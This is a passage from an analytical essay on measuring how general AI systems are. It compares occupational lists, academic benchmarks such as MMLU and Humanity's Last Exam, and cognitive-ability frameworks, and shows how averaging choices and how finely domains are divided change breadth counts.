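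The filter also changes what a high score means. The US occupational classification behind O*NET has 867 detailed occupations, so a system that passed in all 117 that Sun and colleagues kept would score 100% on the filtered list and 13% on the full one. The filter makes sense for comparing chatbots with each other, because no chatbot can repair a roof, and including roofers would lower every chatbot's score without helping to tell them apart. It is harder to justify if the question is whether a system is general in any absolute sense, or if some of the systems control robots. An evaluator can answer most of this objection by publishing both figures. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, kept physical work on their lists.

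Moving up from tasks to activities removes many of O*NET's near-duplicates, such as recommending economic policies and advising on them. Another solution is to use the verb-and-object pairs that Cai and colleagues extracted. For example, they reduce "select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" to "select method", which they place under "select", then "decide", then "create information". The full structure's 39,603 activities would be a bad denominator for a breadth count because they include 20,950 original O*NET tasks as well as the pairs, and so list much of the same work twice. Counting only the pairs would be better.

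Nobody is going to test a system on all 15,989 pairs, either. Cai and colleagues suggest that if AI can do a general activity, it can probably do the more specific ones below it, unless evidence suggests otherwise. A system that can write would get credit for writing reports and emails without a separate test. They give deeply personal love letters as a likely exception. The shortcut is reasonable for guessing where AI might be useful, but in a breadth count it would turn one pass into hundreds by assuming roughly what the count was supposed to test.

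O*NET's American origin is a bigger problem for deciding which occupations matter than for describing the work they involve. An accountant in Nairobi does much the same work as one in Chicago, although the tax law is different. But GDPval's threshold of 5% of US GDP leaves out agriculture, which would easily qualify in many poorer countries. None of its 44 occupations is a teaching job, and Sun and colleagues found that two leading models scored lowest in education. A European regulator could use ESCO, the EU's own classification of skills and occupations, but would have to redo much of the work that researchers have already done with O*NET.

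A list of occupations omits unpaid work by design. Tomlinson and colleagues instructed their classifier to match a conversation to no activity if it was unrelated to work. However, many unpaid activities have a paid version. People cook both for their families and in restaurants, and a system's ability to plan a meal doesn't depend on whether the cook is paid. The paid version is a poor proxy for activities such as keeping a lonely person company over several years, a use of chatbots that some regulators care about a lot.

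The same reply works less well for crime. O*NET describes lawful jobs, so it has no entry for running a fraud or making a weapon to kill civilians. It does cover chemists, private detectives and penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computers. Much of what these people know would also help a criminal. But their jobs rarely require them to choose victims, launder money or avoid the police, so a system could become good at these things without scoring higher on O*NET's tasks.

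Finally, O*NET can't list jobs that no human has. AI systems now grade thousands of answers from other AI systems or coordinate hundreds of copies of themselves, and no occupation corresponds to either. The four subdomains that Sun and colleagues added don't solve this, because they cover new work that human professionals already do. O*NET's activity levels are more useful here than its job levels, because they can describe what a chatbot does even though O*NET has no chatbot occupation. Tomlinson and colleagues labelled what the user was trying to do separately from what Copilot did, and in 40% of conversations the two sets of activities didn't overlap. For example, a user might be trying to fix a printer while Copilot was explaining and teaching, and O*NET has entries for all of these activities.

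## Using a list of academic subjects

Schools and universities maintain another ready-made list of domains. Exams already exist for most academic subjects, a computer can mark many of them, and human results are often available for comparison. An evaluator can therefore count the subjects a model passes in with little effort. Since 2020, AI researchers have often used MMLU or one of its successors for this.

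### How MMLU came to have 57 subjects

MMLU is named after the paper *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, and others were written for undergraduate courses or for readers of Oxford University Press books.

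Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the questions into 57 subjects in four groups: 19 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), 13 in the humanities, 12 in the social sciences and 13 under "other". The last group contains subjects that didn't fit elsewhere or had too few freely available questions, so it combines medicine, accounting and nutrition. They give no rule for stopping at 57, though they note that a well-known set of Atari games has the same number. The list includes US foreign policy but no other country's, and has no entry for literature or music.

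Some fields appear at several levels. Mathematics has elementary, high school and college versions. Physics also has three, if "conceptual physics" counts as the easiest. Biology, chemistry and computer science each have a high school and a college version, medicine has a college and a professional version, and psychology has a high school and a professional version. Merging only these versions turns 16 entries into 7 and leaves 48 subjects in the list.

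Many of the 48 subjects still belong to the same field as another, such as microeconomics and macroeconomics. Merging those as well leaves 19 fields. Five of them have only one entry each in the original list: astronomy, electrical engineering, geography, sociology and world religions. The other 14 fields cover the remaining 52 entries.

| Field | MMLU subjects merged | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Elementary, high school and college mathematics; abstract algebra; statistics | 5 |
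| Physics | Conceptual, high school and college physics | 3 |
| Chemistry | High school and college chemistry | 2 |
| Biology | High school and college biology | 2 |
| Computing | High school and college computer science; computer security; machine learning | 4 |
| Medicine and health | College and professional medicine; clinical knowledge; anatomy; medical genetics; virology; nutrition; human aging; human sexuality | 9 |
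| Psychology | High school and professional psychology | 2 |
| Economics | Microeconomics; macroeconomics; econometrics | 3 |
| Politics | Government and politics; US foreign policy; security studies | 3 |
| History | European, US and world history; prehistory | 4 |
| Law | Professional law; international law; jurisprudence | 3 |
| Philosophy | Philosophy; formal logic; logical fallacies; moral disputes; moral scenarios | 5 |
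| Business | Management; marketing; accounting; business ethics; public relations | 5 |
| General knowledge | Global facts; miscellaneous | 2 |

Someone else might put human sexuality under psychology or astronomy under physics, so 19 is one of several reasonable counts. A system that failed every medical subject and passed all the others would score 48 out of 57 (84%) on the original list and 18 out of 19 (95%) on the merged one.

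Merging levels also requires deciding which level a system must pass. A system that passes at college level may not pass at the levels below. The strongest version of GPT-3, for example, scored 35.0% in college mathematics but only 29.9% in elementary mathematics.

### Averaging over questions or over subjects

People usually report MMLU results as one average instead of a count of passes. For a test with k subjects, where subject i has nᵢ questions and the model scores sᵢ, there are two ways to calculate it:

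average over questions = (n₁s₁ + … + nₖsₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ)

average over subjects = (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k

The question average weights each subject by its number of questions. Each subject in MMLU's test set of 14,079 questions has at least 100, but professional law has over 1,500, presumably because practice questions for the US bar exam were easy to find. Law therefore accounts for about 11% of the question average, compared with 1.8% of the subject average, which weights all subjects equally.

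Suppose model A scores 90% in every subject except professional law, where it scores 40%, and model B scores 86% in everything. Taking professional law as 1,500 questions, the results are:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over questions | 84.7% | 86.0% |
| Average over subjects | 89.1% | 86.0% |
| Subjects passed, with a pass mark of 70% | 56 of 57 | 57 of 57 |

A is ahead on the subject average, but B is ahead on the other two measures. Neither average shows that A would perform very poorly as a lawyer.

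The same reversal occurs with real models on a larger test, *SuperGPQA* (2025), which reports each model's average over questions, subfields, fields and disciplines. Averaged over questions, OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting scored 55.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.2%. Averaged over the 13 disciplines, o3-mini scored 48.3% and Claude scored 53.2%. o3-mini scored 62% to Claude's 45% in science, which makes up 37% of the questions, but 46% to Claude's 64% in sociology, which makes up 0.5%. With a pass mark of 50%, Claude would pass in nine disciplines and o3-mini in six, so Claude would have the higher breadth count despite its lower question average.

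### What the later lists changed

By 2024 the leading models' results on MMLU were so close that it was hard to distinguish them by score. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version with 12,032 questions. It has up to ten options per question instead of four, and it adds questions from science and engineering sources. It also merges MMLU's 57 subjects into 14, partly to reduce redundancy. One of the 14 is "other", which was the largest before the team removed easy questions, and it's hard to say what a pass in "other" would mean.

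To exclude easy questions, MMLU-Pro leaves out every MMLU question that more than four of eight fairly small models got right. This removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. A model that fails business on MMLU-Pro has therefore failed on the harder questions, and might still know most of what a business course teaches.

SuperGPQA, by contrast, divides its 13 disciplines into 72 fields and 285 subfields, in order to cover subjects that other tests neglect, such as forestry and food processing. Some subfields are hard to tell apart. Physics has separate entries for thermodynamics, for statistical mechanics, and for thermodynamics and statistical physics. Like MMLU's list, this one reflects where it was made. SuperGPQA's annotators came mainly from leading Chinese universities, and the list has three subfields for traditional Chinese medicine and a whole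 discipline for military science.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 1,000 experts for questions that the best models of the time could not answer. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and 2,500 of these passed review. They span more than a hundred subjects, but 41% are mathematics, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. Among the text-only questions, mathematics accounts for 976 of 2,158, or 45% (*ReThinker*, 2026). A model that solved all the mathematics and nothing else would have scored about 41% on the full exam, while the best model tested at launch scored 13.4%. The exam also excludes questions about weapons of mass destruction, so evaluators need separate tests for dangerous knowledge.

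| Test | Divisions | Questions | Largest division | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 subjects | 14,079 | Professional law, 11% | Over 90% by January 2025 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14 disciplines | 12,032 | Mathematics, 11% | 72.6% at release in 2024 |
| SuperGPQA | 285 subfields in 13 disciplines | 26,529 | Science, 37% | 61.8% at release in 2025 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Over 100 subjects | 2,500 | Mathematics, 41% | 55.5% in August 2026 |

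MMLU is saturated, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. MMLU-Pro is probably saturated or close to it, since the top scorer at its release was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. SuperGPQA's figure is also too old to show how current models would do. Humanity's Last Exam was not yet saturated in August, when the top two models in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* were Claude Fable 5 with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. In September the exam's organisers released a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which the best model has scored about 80%.

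Saturation matters less for counting breadth than for ranking models. If every leading chatbot passes all 57 MMLU subjects, the benchmark can't show which one is best, but it could still distinguish them from a model that only writes code.

A shortage of questions is a bigger problem. If a model's true score in a subject is p and the test has n questions on it, the standard error of the measured score is

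√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with a true score of 50%, the standard error of a subject score is 5 points with MMLU's minimum of 100 questions per subject and 7 points with SuperGPQA's minimum of 50. Humanity's Last Exam has at most 25 questions per subject on average, which gives a standard error of 10 points. The 95% interval is then about 20 points either way, too wide to tell whether the model has passed a subject. Humanity's Last Exam is therefore much less suitable than MMLU for counting the subjects a model has passed, even though it has more subjects.

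### Errors in the questions

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. The experts looked for unclear questions or options, questions with no correct answer or several, and wrong answers in the key. They found errors in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions. The estimate for the whole test is lower, at 6.49%, because it weights each subject by its number of questions. This is another case where averaging over subjects gives a different result from averaging over questions.

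Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the questions checked, often on simple matters such as how to describe a pandemic. For one question, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Gema and colleagues suspect that most of these errors arose when the questions were copied into the dataset from a textbook's website or files.

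The audit then tested ten leading models on the virology questions. They scored 55% to 60% on the full set and 86% to 93% on only the sound questions. With a pass mark of 70%, the errors alone would make all ten models fail virology. A 30-point correction in one subject would raise a model's average across subjects by only about half a point, but it would add a whole domain to the model's breadth count. An evaluator who counts passes therefore needs to check every subject, however small, for errors.

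Newer tests have similar problems. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong, and the exam's organisers partly confirmed this.

### From passing exams to being competent

Suppose a model passes well-designed exams in 57 subjects. Concluding that it is competent in 57 domains requires assuming that the passes don't depend on the exam format, that they are separate achievements, that the model hadn't already seen the answers, and that people who can answer exam questions about a subject can also do the work in that subject.

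Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores 60 + 40/4 = 70% with four options, but 60 + 40/10 = 64% with ten. If the pass mark is 70%, it passes with four options and fails with ten. GPT-4o fell from 88.7% on MMLU to 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, although some of that drop must be due to harder questions. Scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Wang, Ma and colleagues tried 24 reasonable wordings, MMLU scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 11, while MMLU-Pro scores varied by about 2. Any such effect could move a model across the pass mark in many subjects at once, because all 57 exams have the same format.

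The exams also all require reading and recall. Letting GPT-4o reason step by step before answering improved its score by 19 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU, which suggests that MMLU mostly tests what a model remembers. A model that reads well and has absorbed much of the internet might pass most of the 57 exams for that reason alone. If scores in different subjects nearly always rise together, 57 passes provide much less information than 57 independent ones would.

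This objection is weaker than it looks. Human lawyers and doctors also rely on reading and memory, yet people treat law and medicine as separate domains. Relying on recall also didn't give early models uniform scores. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved a lot of calculation. Shared skills are a reason to discount the number of passes, but each pass is still genuine.

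Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, undermines individual passes. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for it in GPT-3. A model that has memorised a question should predict its wording unusually well and answer it correctly. But GPT-3 was, if anything, less accurate in subjects whose questions it predicted better (the correlation was −0.43 without worked examples in the prompt). That was reassuring in 2020, but the questions have been public ever since, so later models may have trained on them.

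Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of memorisation in later models. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched MMLU's key about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons correctly should disagree with it. But many of the faulty law questions didn't say which country's law applied, and a model could reach the key's answer by guessing that an American exam meant American law. As more direct evidence, the SuperGPQA team reports that several leading models often reproduced both the wrong answers and the faulty reasoning of online exercise sites.

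Writing new questions to avoid contamination can also change a test's mix of subjects. *MMLU-CF* (2024) is a remake of MMLU designed to avoid contamination. Computer science makes up 13.1% of its test set, compared with about 3% of MMLU under MMLU-Pro's grouping, and models did worst in that subject. If a model scores lower on the remake, the new mix of subjects may be part of the reason.

The gap between exams and practice is the most serious problem. MMLU's professional law questions describe a dispute and offer four conclusions, whereas a lawyer must find the facts, decide which ones matter, and draft something that will survive an opponent's scrutiny. Leading models scored above 90% on MMLU by January 2025, yet GPT-5.5, a much later model, still failed most of its projects in *Agents' Last Exam*. A project had to earn full marks to pass, which is a strict standard, though clients can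 be just as strict. Phan and colleagues caution that a high score on their exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, would not alone suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

### Whether exams predict other performance

A defender of exams can reply that no test reproduces a whole job, and that a test only needs to predict how well someone will do the job. Medical licensing boards use exams, alongside supervised training, because people who know more about a job tend to do it better. If a model's exam scores also predict its performance outside the exam, an evaluator can use them in the same way.

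There is some evidence that model rankings don't depend entirely on the multiple-choice format. Five models appear in the early 2025 results for both SuperGPQA, which is multiple choice, and Humanity's Last Exam, which mostly requires short written answers. In eight of the ten possible pairs, the same model scored higher on both tests. Both exceptions involve o3-mini, which did relatively better on Humanity's Last Exam, where more of the questions are mathematical. However, five models are very few, and most of them scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam.

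Exam results have also improved alongside results on realistic work. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam roughly quadrupled between January 2025 and August 2026, and the best results on GDPval also rose steeply. This fits the idea that exams and work draw on the same underlying abilities, but it is weak evidence that a model's exam score predicts its work, because almost every AI benchmark has risen over this period. Among the strongest models, the one with the higher exam score can do worse on realistic work. Claude Fable 5 led Humanity's Last Exam in August but was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's figures for *Agents' Last Exam*.

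Evidence that exams predict human performance also doesn't simply carry over to language models. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually spent years reading cases, arguing with classmates and meeting deadlines, so the pass is a sign of many skills that the exam doesn't test. A language model can pass without any of those skills. GPT-3 was better at college medicine than at elementary arithmetic, which would be very strange in a medical student.

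Even a perfect correlation between exam scores and performance on real work would not justify the count. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a law exam, and 30%, 40% and 50% on real legal work. The exam scores predict the order of the models and the gaps between them exactly, but if the pass mark is 60% for both, all three models pass the exam and fail the work. A breadth count depends on whether a system meets an absolute standard in each domain, and a correlation does not show which exam score corresponds to that standard. An evaluator would have to test some models on both the exam and the work, then set the exam's pass mark at the score that corresponds to acceptable work. They would have to repeat this for each domain, because the gap between exam and work scores may be larger in law than in mathematics.

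Failing an exam is usually more informative than passing one. A chatbot that can't answer basic questions about drug interactions is unlikely to be a competent pharmacist, so an evaluator could use inexpensive exams to rule out domains and save realistic tests for the rest. This works for language models but not for every kind of AI, since AlphaZero plays chess extremely well but would fail any written exam on it.

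## Using a list of cognitive abilities

Lists of occupations and school subjects have dozens to thousands of entries, and still leave out tasks that nobody does yet. A list of mental abilities could be much shorter, because very different tasks require the same abilities, such as memory and reasoning. Psychologists have worked on such lists for over a century to describe how people differ, and AI researchers have adapted them for machines.

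### How psychologists arrived at their list

A common starting point is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognitive abilities. It comes mainly from factor analysis of test scores, in which researchers look for a few hidden variables, called factors, that would produce the correlations between tests. If a vocabulary test and a general knowledge test each correlate 0.8 with one factor and have nothing else in common, they should correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. When many pairs of scores fit such a pattern, researchers treat the factor as an ability.

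The factors also correlate with each other, so researchers can repeat the analysis on them to produce a hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones in the middle and a single factor for general intelligence, known as g, at the top. Ten of the broad abilities are primary, such as reasoning and short-term memory. The other six cover the senses, movement and specialised knowledge.

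### The AGI score

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, later used this theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI as broadly capable as a human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-wrote, sets the standard at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives each of ten domains 10 points out of 100 and divides those points among 47 narrower parts in total.

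| Domain | Parts and their points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
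| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
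| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. One sample task is to summarize the end of a novel draft that the user showed the model the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this weakness to amnesia, because the model has to relearn the context in every conversation. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, so the table is a better guide to how the scoring works than to what current systems can do.

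The total gives partial credit and has no pass mark within a domain, so it is not a breadth count. Choosing a pass mark would turn the same scores into a count. GPT-5 would pass eight of the ten domains with a pass mark of 4 points, five with a pass mark of 5, four with a pass mark of 7, and two with a pass mark of the full 10.

Different people may also give a model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they provide no fixed set of questions and expect people to judge results by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test questions, but a company and a regulator could disagree about a score without either having made an obvious mistake.

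### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its own list in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Eight of their ten "faculties" are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

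Both lists have ten entries, but they divide the mind differently.

| | AGI score | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A domain | Part of reasoning and of problem solving |
| Hearing | A domain | Part of perception |
| Working memory | A domain | Part of executive functions |
| Speed | A domain | Outside the list, measured separately |
| Social skills | Spread over several domains | A faculty |
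| Metacognition | No domain of its own | A faculty |

DeepMind's researchers propose testing each faculty with several kinds of private tasks that developers cannot have trained on, and having a third party check the results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system's score in a faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. The AGI score uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, but does not base that standard on a comparable sample.

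Burnell and colleagues say that a system scoring above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. If this were the cut-off for generality, most people in the reference sample would fail it, even though human intelligence is considered general. Only 1 person in 1,024 would pass if the faculties were unrelated, and 1 in 11 would pass if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve.

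The profiles in the DeepMind paper are all of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that there are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build more.

### Rating the demands of each question

Another approach is to measure what tasks require before measuring what systems can do. In 2021, Tolan and colleagues used a list of 14 abilities drawn from human psychology, research on animal minds and AI. They marked each ability as needed or not needed for tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks. The shared list lets researchers compare what a job requires with what a benchmark tests.

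Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, turned the yes-or-no ratings into levels. They adapted the seven broad abilities that apply to language models working with text, and dropped others such as hearing. By subdividing some of the seven they obtained 11 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and modelling other minds. They added five scales for kinds of knowledge, one for how unusual a question is, and one for how long it would take a competent person. The resulting test, called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), works as follows:

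1. The researchers wrote a rubric for each of the 18 scales, with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For natural science, level 1 is what people learn in elementary school, level 3 is high school and level 5 is graduate study.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. About a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
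4. To measure one ability, the evaluator leaves out every question that has a higher rating on some other scale, so that failures are more likely to come from the ability of interest.
5. The evaluator plots the model's success rate at each level and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

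where d is the demand level of the question, a is the model's ability and k is how steeply success falls as demand rises. When d equals a, the chance of success is one half. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If k were 1 (an invented value), it would succeed on about 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions.

Ability measured this way does not depend on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of the natural science questions right. Adding many copies of the level 5 questions would lower that score below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not change. A pass mark of "level 4" therefore has a more stable meaning than a pass mark of 70%.

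GPT-4o's ratings seem fairly reliable. On a sample of questions, they had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus ratings of five people.

ADeLe rates current AI much more favorably than the AGI score does. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a forum post, compared 21 models on ten groups of these scales and found that in each group at least one model, though not necessarily the same one, had passed level 5. The battery has no questions above level 5, so estimates above it are uncertain. The comparison included no Claude models. ADeLe also has no scales for seeing, hearing or remembering earlier conversations, areas where GPT-5 lost many of its points on the AGI score.

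### Whether a few abilities can stand for many tasks

An ability list is attractive mainly because it might cover tasks nobody has invented yet. For example, an evaluator could rate how much attention, reasoning and knowledge of other minds it takes to coordinate hundreds of copies of an AI system. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, facing a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure, because the task requires 4 in the second ability and the system has only 2.

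They tested this idea by training a predictor for each model, using only each question's ratings as input. The predictors distinguished successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives on types of question they had seen before, and clearly better on new tasks and new benchmarks. This is the best evidence so far for ability lists, but all the new tasks were written questions, which are very different from a job lasting several weeks.

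Even if abilities do predict performance, the number of abilities a system has is not the share of tasks it can do. Most tasks need several abilities at once. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Suppose a system has eight abilities out of ten, and every task requires three of the ten, with all combinations equally common. The share of tasks for which it has all three abilities is

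(8 × 7 × 6) / (10 × 9 × 8) = 47%

If each task requires five abilities, the share of tasks the system can do falls to 22%. A system that looks 80% general on an ability list might therefore fail most tasks.

A system might also do better than this, because it can sometimes use one ability to make up for another. A model with no long-term memory can reread its notes, and a model that invents facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a false impression of generality. Rereading, for example, takes more computation as the notes grow and fails once they cover weeks of work. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools. They admit that a history test then measures how well a system searches the web and not what it remembers. Testing a product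 with its tools seems right for deciding what it can do, but the result may not apply to tasks where those tools are unavailable.

#### Human factors and machine factors

The CHC abilities describe how people differ, and AI systems may differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues note that factor analyses published only months apart found different factors in language models, because the sampled models had changed. They also consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI, but these two make up 20 of the AGI score's 100 points. Without them, GPT-5 would have 50 points out of 80, or 62.5%.

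A system that matches human answers may produce them in a different way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about Centaur, a language model trained on over ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. On one well-known decision task, other language models, given only a description of the task, matched human behaviour almost as closely as Centaur did. Matching people's choices is therefore weak evidence that a system thinks as people do.

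A model can pass a test without the skills that usually go with it in people, as with the bar exam. Someone who can repeat a list of digits backwards has a memory that also helps with mental arithmetic, whereas a model may reverse the digits by some other means. This matters even for a breadth count, which needs only a system's results, because a model that passes one test may still fail at related tasks.

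Hendrycks and colleagues justify using a list of human abilities by saying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is reasonable if the question is whether an AI matches a human, since the list then serves as a standard and needn't describe how the machine works. Burnell and colleagues also say they measure what a system accomplishes, not how. They expect some human abilities to be irrelevant to AI, and mention abilities that AI has and people lack, such as perceiving the world by laser scanning. ADeLe avoids the changing factors because a model's profile depends only on its own answers. The other two lists lack comparable evidence that their scores predict performance on new tasks.

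#### Abilities that come apart

Language models can also be strong in one part of an ability and very weak in another. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for distinguishing speech sounds, which includes judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A person who could do the first would rarely fail the second. In four of the ten domains (reasoning, working memory, hearing and speed), GPT-5 got full marks on at least one part and zero on another. Knowing only whether it passed one of these domains would reveal little about how it did on each part.

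Uneven abilities also distort ADeLe's measurements. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science, and a model with ability 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science. The model will probably fail because it doesn't know the natural science. But because the question's formal science level is higher, ADeLe counts the failure against formal science and leaves the question out when measuring natural science.

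Hendrycks and colleagues think workarounds mislead people into believing that AI abilities are too jagged to study systematically. They argue that testing each part separately, as their method does, shows where the gaps are. This is a good reason to publish all 47 results, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use only the ten totals, and an evaluator who needs all 47 loses much of the convenience of a short list.

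#### Choosing what goes on the list

In the AGI score, speed and hearing each carry the same weight as reasoning. Moving a mouse pointer quickly earns one point, the same as planning. DeepMind's researchers keep speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Removing speed from the AGI score would raise GPT-5's result from 57% to 60%.

Like O*NET, the CHC list limits AI developers' freedom to choose abilities that suit their systems, because they didn't write it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that nobody can claim success on a favourable subset of the CHC abilities. Developers would have a reason to try, since GPT-5 got 90% of the points in its four best domains and 35% in the other six. But Aguilera Briones adds that researchers still have to choose the weights and how to adapt human tests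 to machines, because the theory doesn't settle either.

Researchers who start from CHC have made these choices differently. McGrew's list has one entry for long-term memory, while the AGI score has separate domains for storage and retrieval, so a system that can't remember anything new loses 10 points instead of 5. The measure of generality that Da Pelo and colleagues use also takes its domains from CHC, but gives half the weight to sensory and motor ability. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) justifies separating out that ability on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. The AGI score leaves out touch and motor skills because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of a machine's sensors and limbs.

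Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their list of abilities is incomplete and that other weights could be reasonable. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they recommend publishing the full profile because the total can hide a serious gap. A system with no long-term memory storage could still score 90%. A regulator that published all ten scores would still need a rule for deciding which profiles count as general.

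## Choosing how finely to divide the list

After choosing a list, a designer still has to choose how finely to divide it, and that choice can determine which of two systems looks more general. O*NET describes the same work as 41 general activities or as about 19,000 tasks, and the AGI score can be divided into 10 domains or 47 parts.

Suppose a list has twelve tasks, six in office work and two each in law, medicine and engineering. System A passes all six office tasks and nothing else. System B passes one task in each area. The cut-off is 40%.

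| What the designer counts | System A | System B | Which is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 6/12 = 50% | 4/12 = 33% | A |
| Areas, where a pass takes half the tasks | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% | B |
| Areas, where a pass takes every task | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% | Neither |

If passing half the tasks in an area is enough, B fails only office work, where it passes one task in six. A does well on the task count because the designer wrote three times as many tasks for office work as for any other area.

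A passes either everything in an area or nothing, so its score by area is the same under both pass rules. B's score drops from 75% to zero under the stricter rule. GPT-5's uneven results on the AGI score suggest that many real systems are more like B.

### How splitting changes the result

Take a list of n equally weighted domains, of which a system passes k. If the designer splits a passed domain into m parts and the system passes them all, its share changes from k/n to

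(k + m − 1) / (n + m − 1)

This share is higher than before, unless the system already passed every domain. If the designer splits a failed domain and the system fails every part, the share falls to k/(n + m − 1), unless it was already zero. Merging the parts again reverses these changes.

A designer can push the share of fields passed as close to 100% or zero as they like by repeatedly splitting fields. If the code-only model passes only software out of ten fields, splitting software into nine parts gives it 9 passes out of 18, which meets a cut-off of one half.

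Usually a system passes some of the parts and fails others. If it passes j of the m parts of a domain it used to pass, its share rises only if

(j − 1) / (m − 1) > k / n

For example, a system passes three of five domains, or 60%, and the designer then splits one of those three into four, which brings the total to eight. If the system passes three of the four new domains, its share rises to 5/8, or 62.5%. If it passes only two, its share falls to 4/8, or 50%.

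Some rules require a system to pass every domain, not just a share of them. Under these rules, splitting a domain can make the test harder but never easier, provided that any system that passes all the parts would also pass the whole. That holds if the score for the whole is the average of the scores for the parts and the pass mark stays the same. With a pass mark of 70, a system that scores 90 in drafting contracts and 50 in reviewing them passes "contracts" with an average of 70, but fails if the two skills are listed separately. But a system might pass a separate test of each step of an audit and still lose track during a complete audit, so a list of steps would be easier to pass than a single entry for audits.

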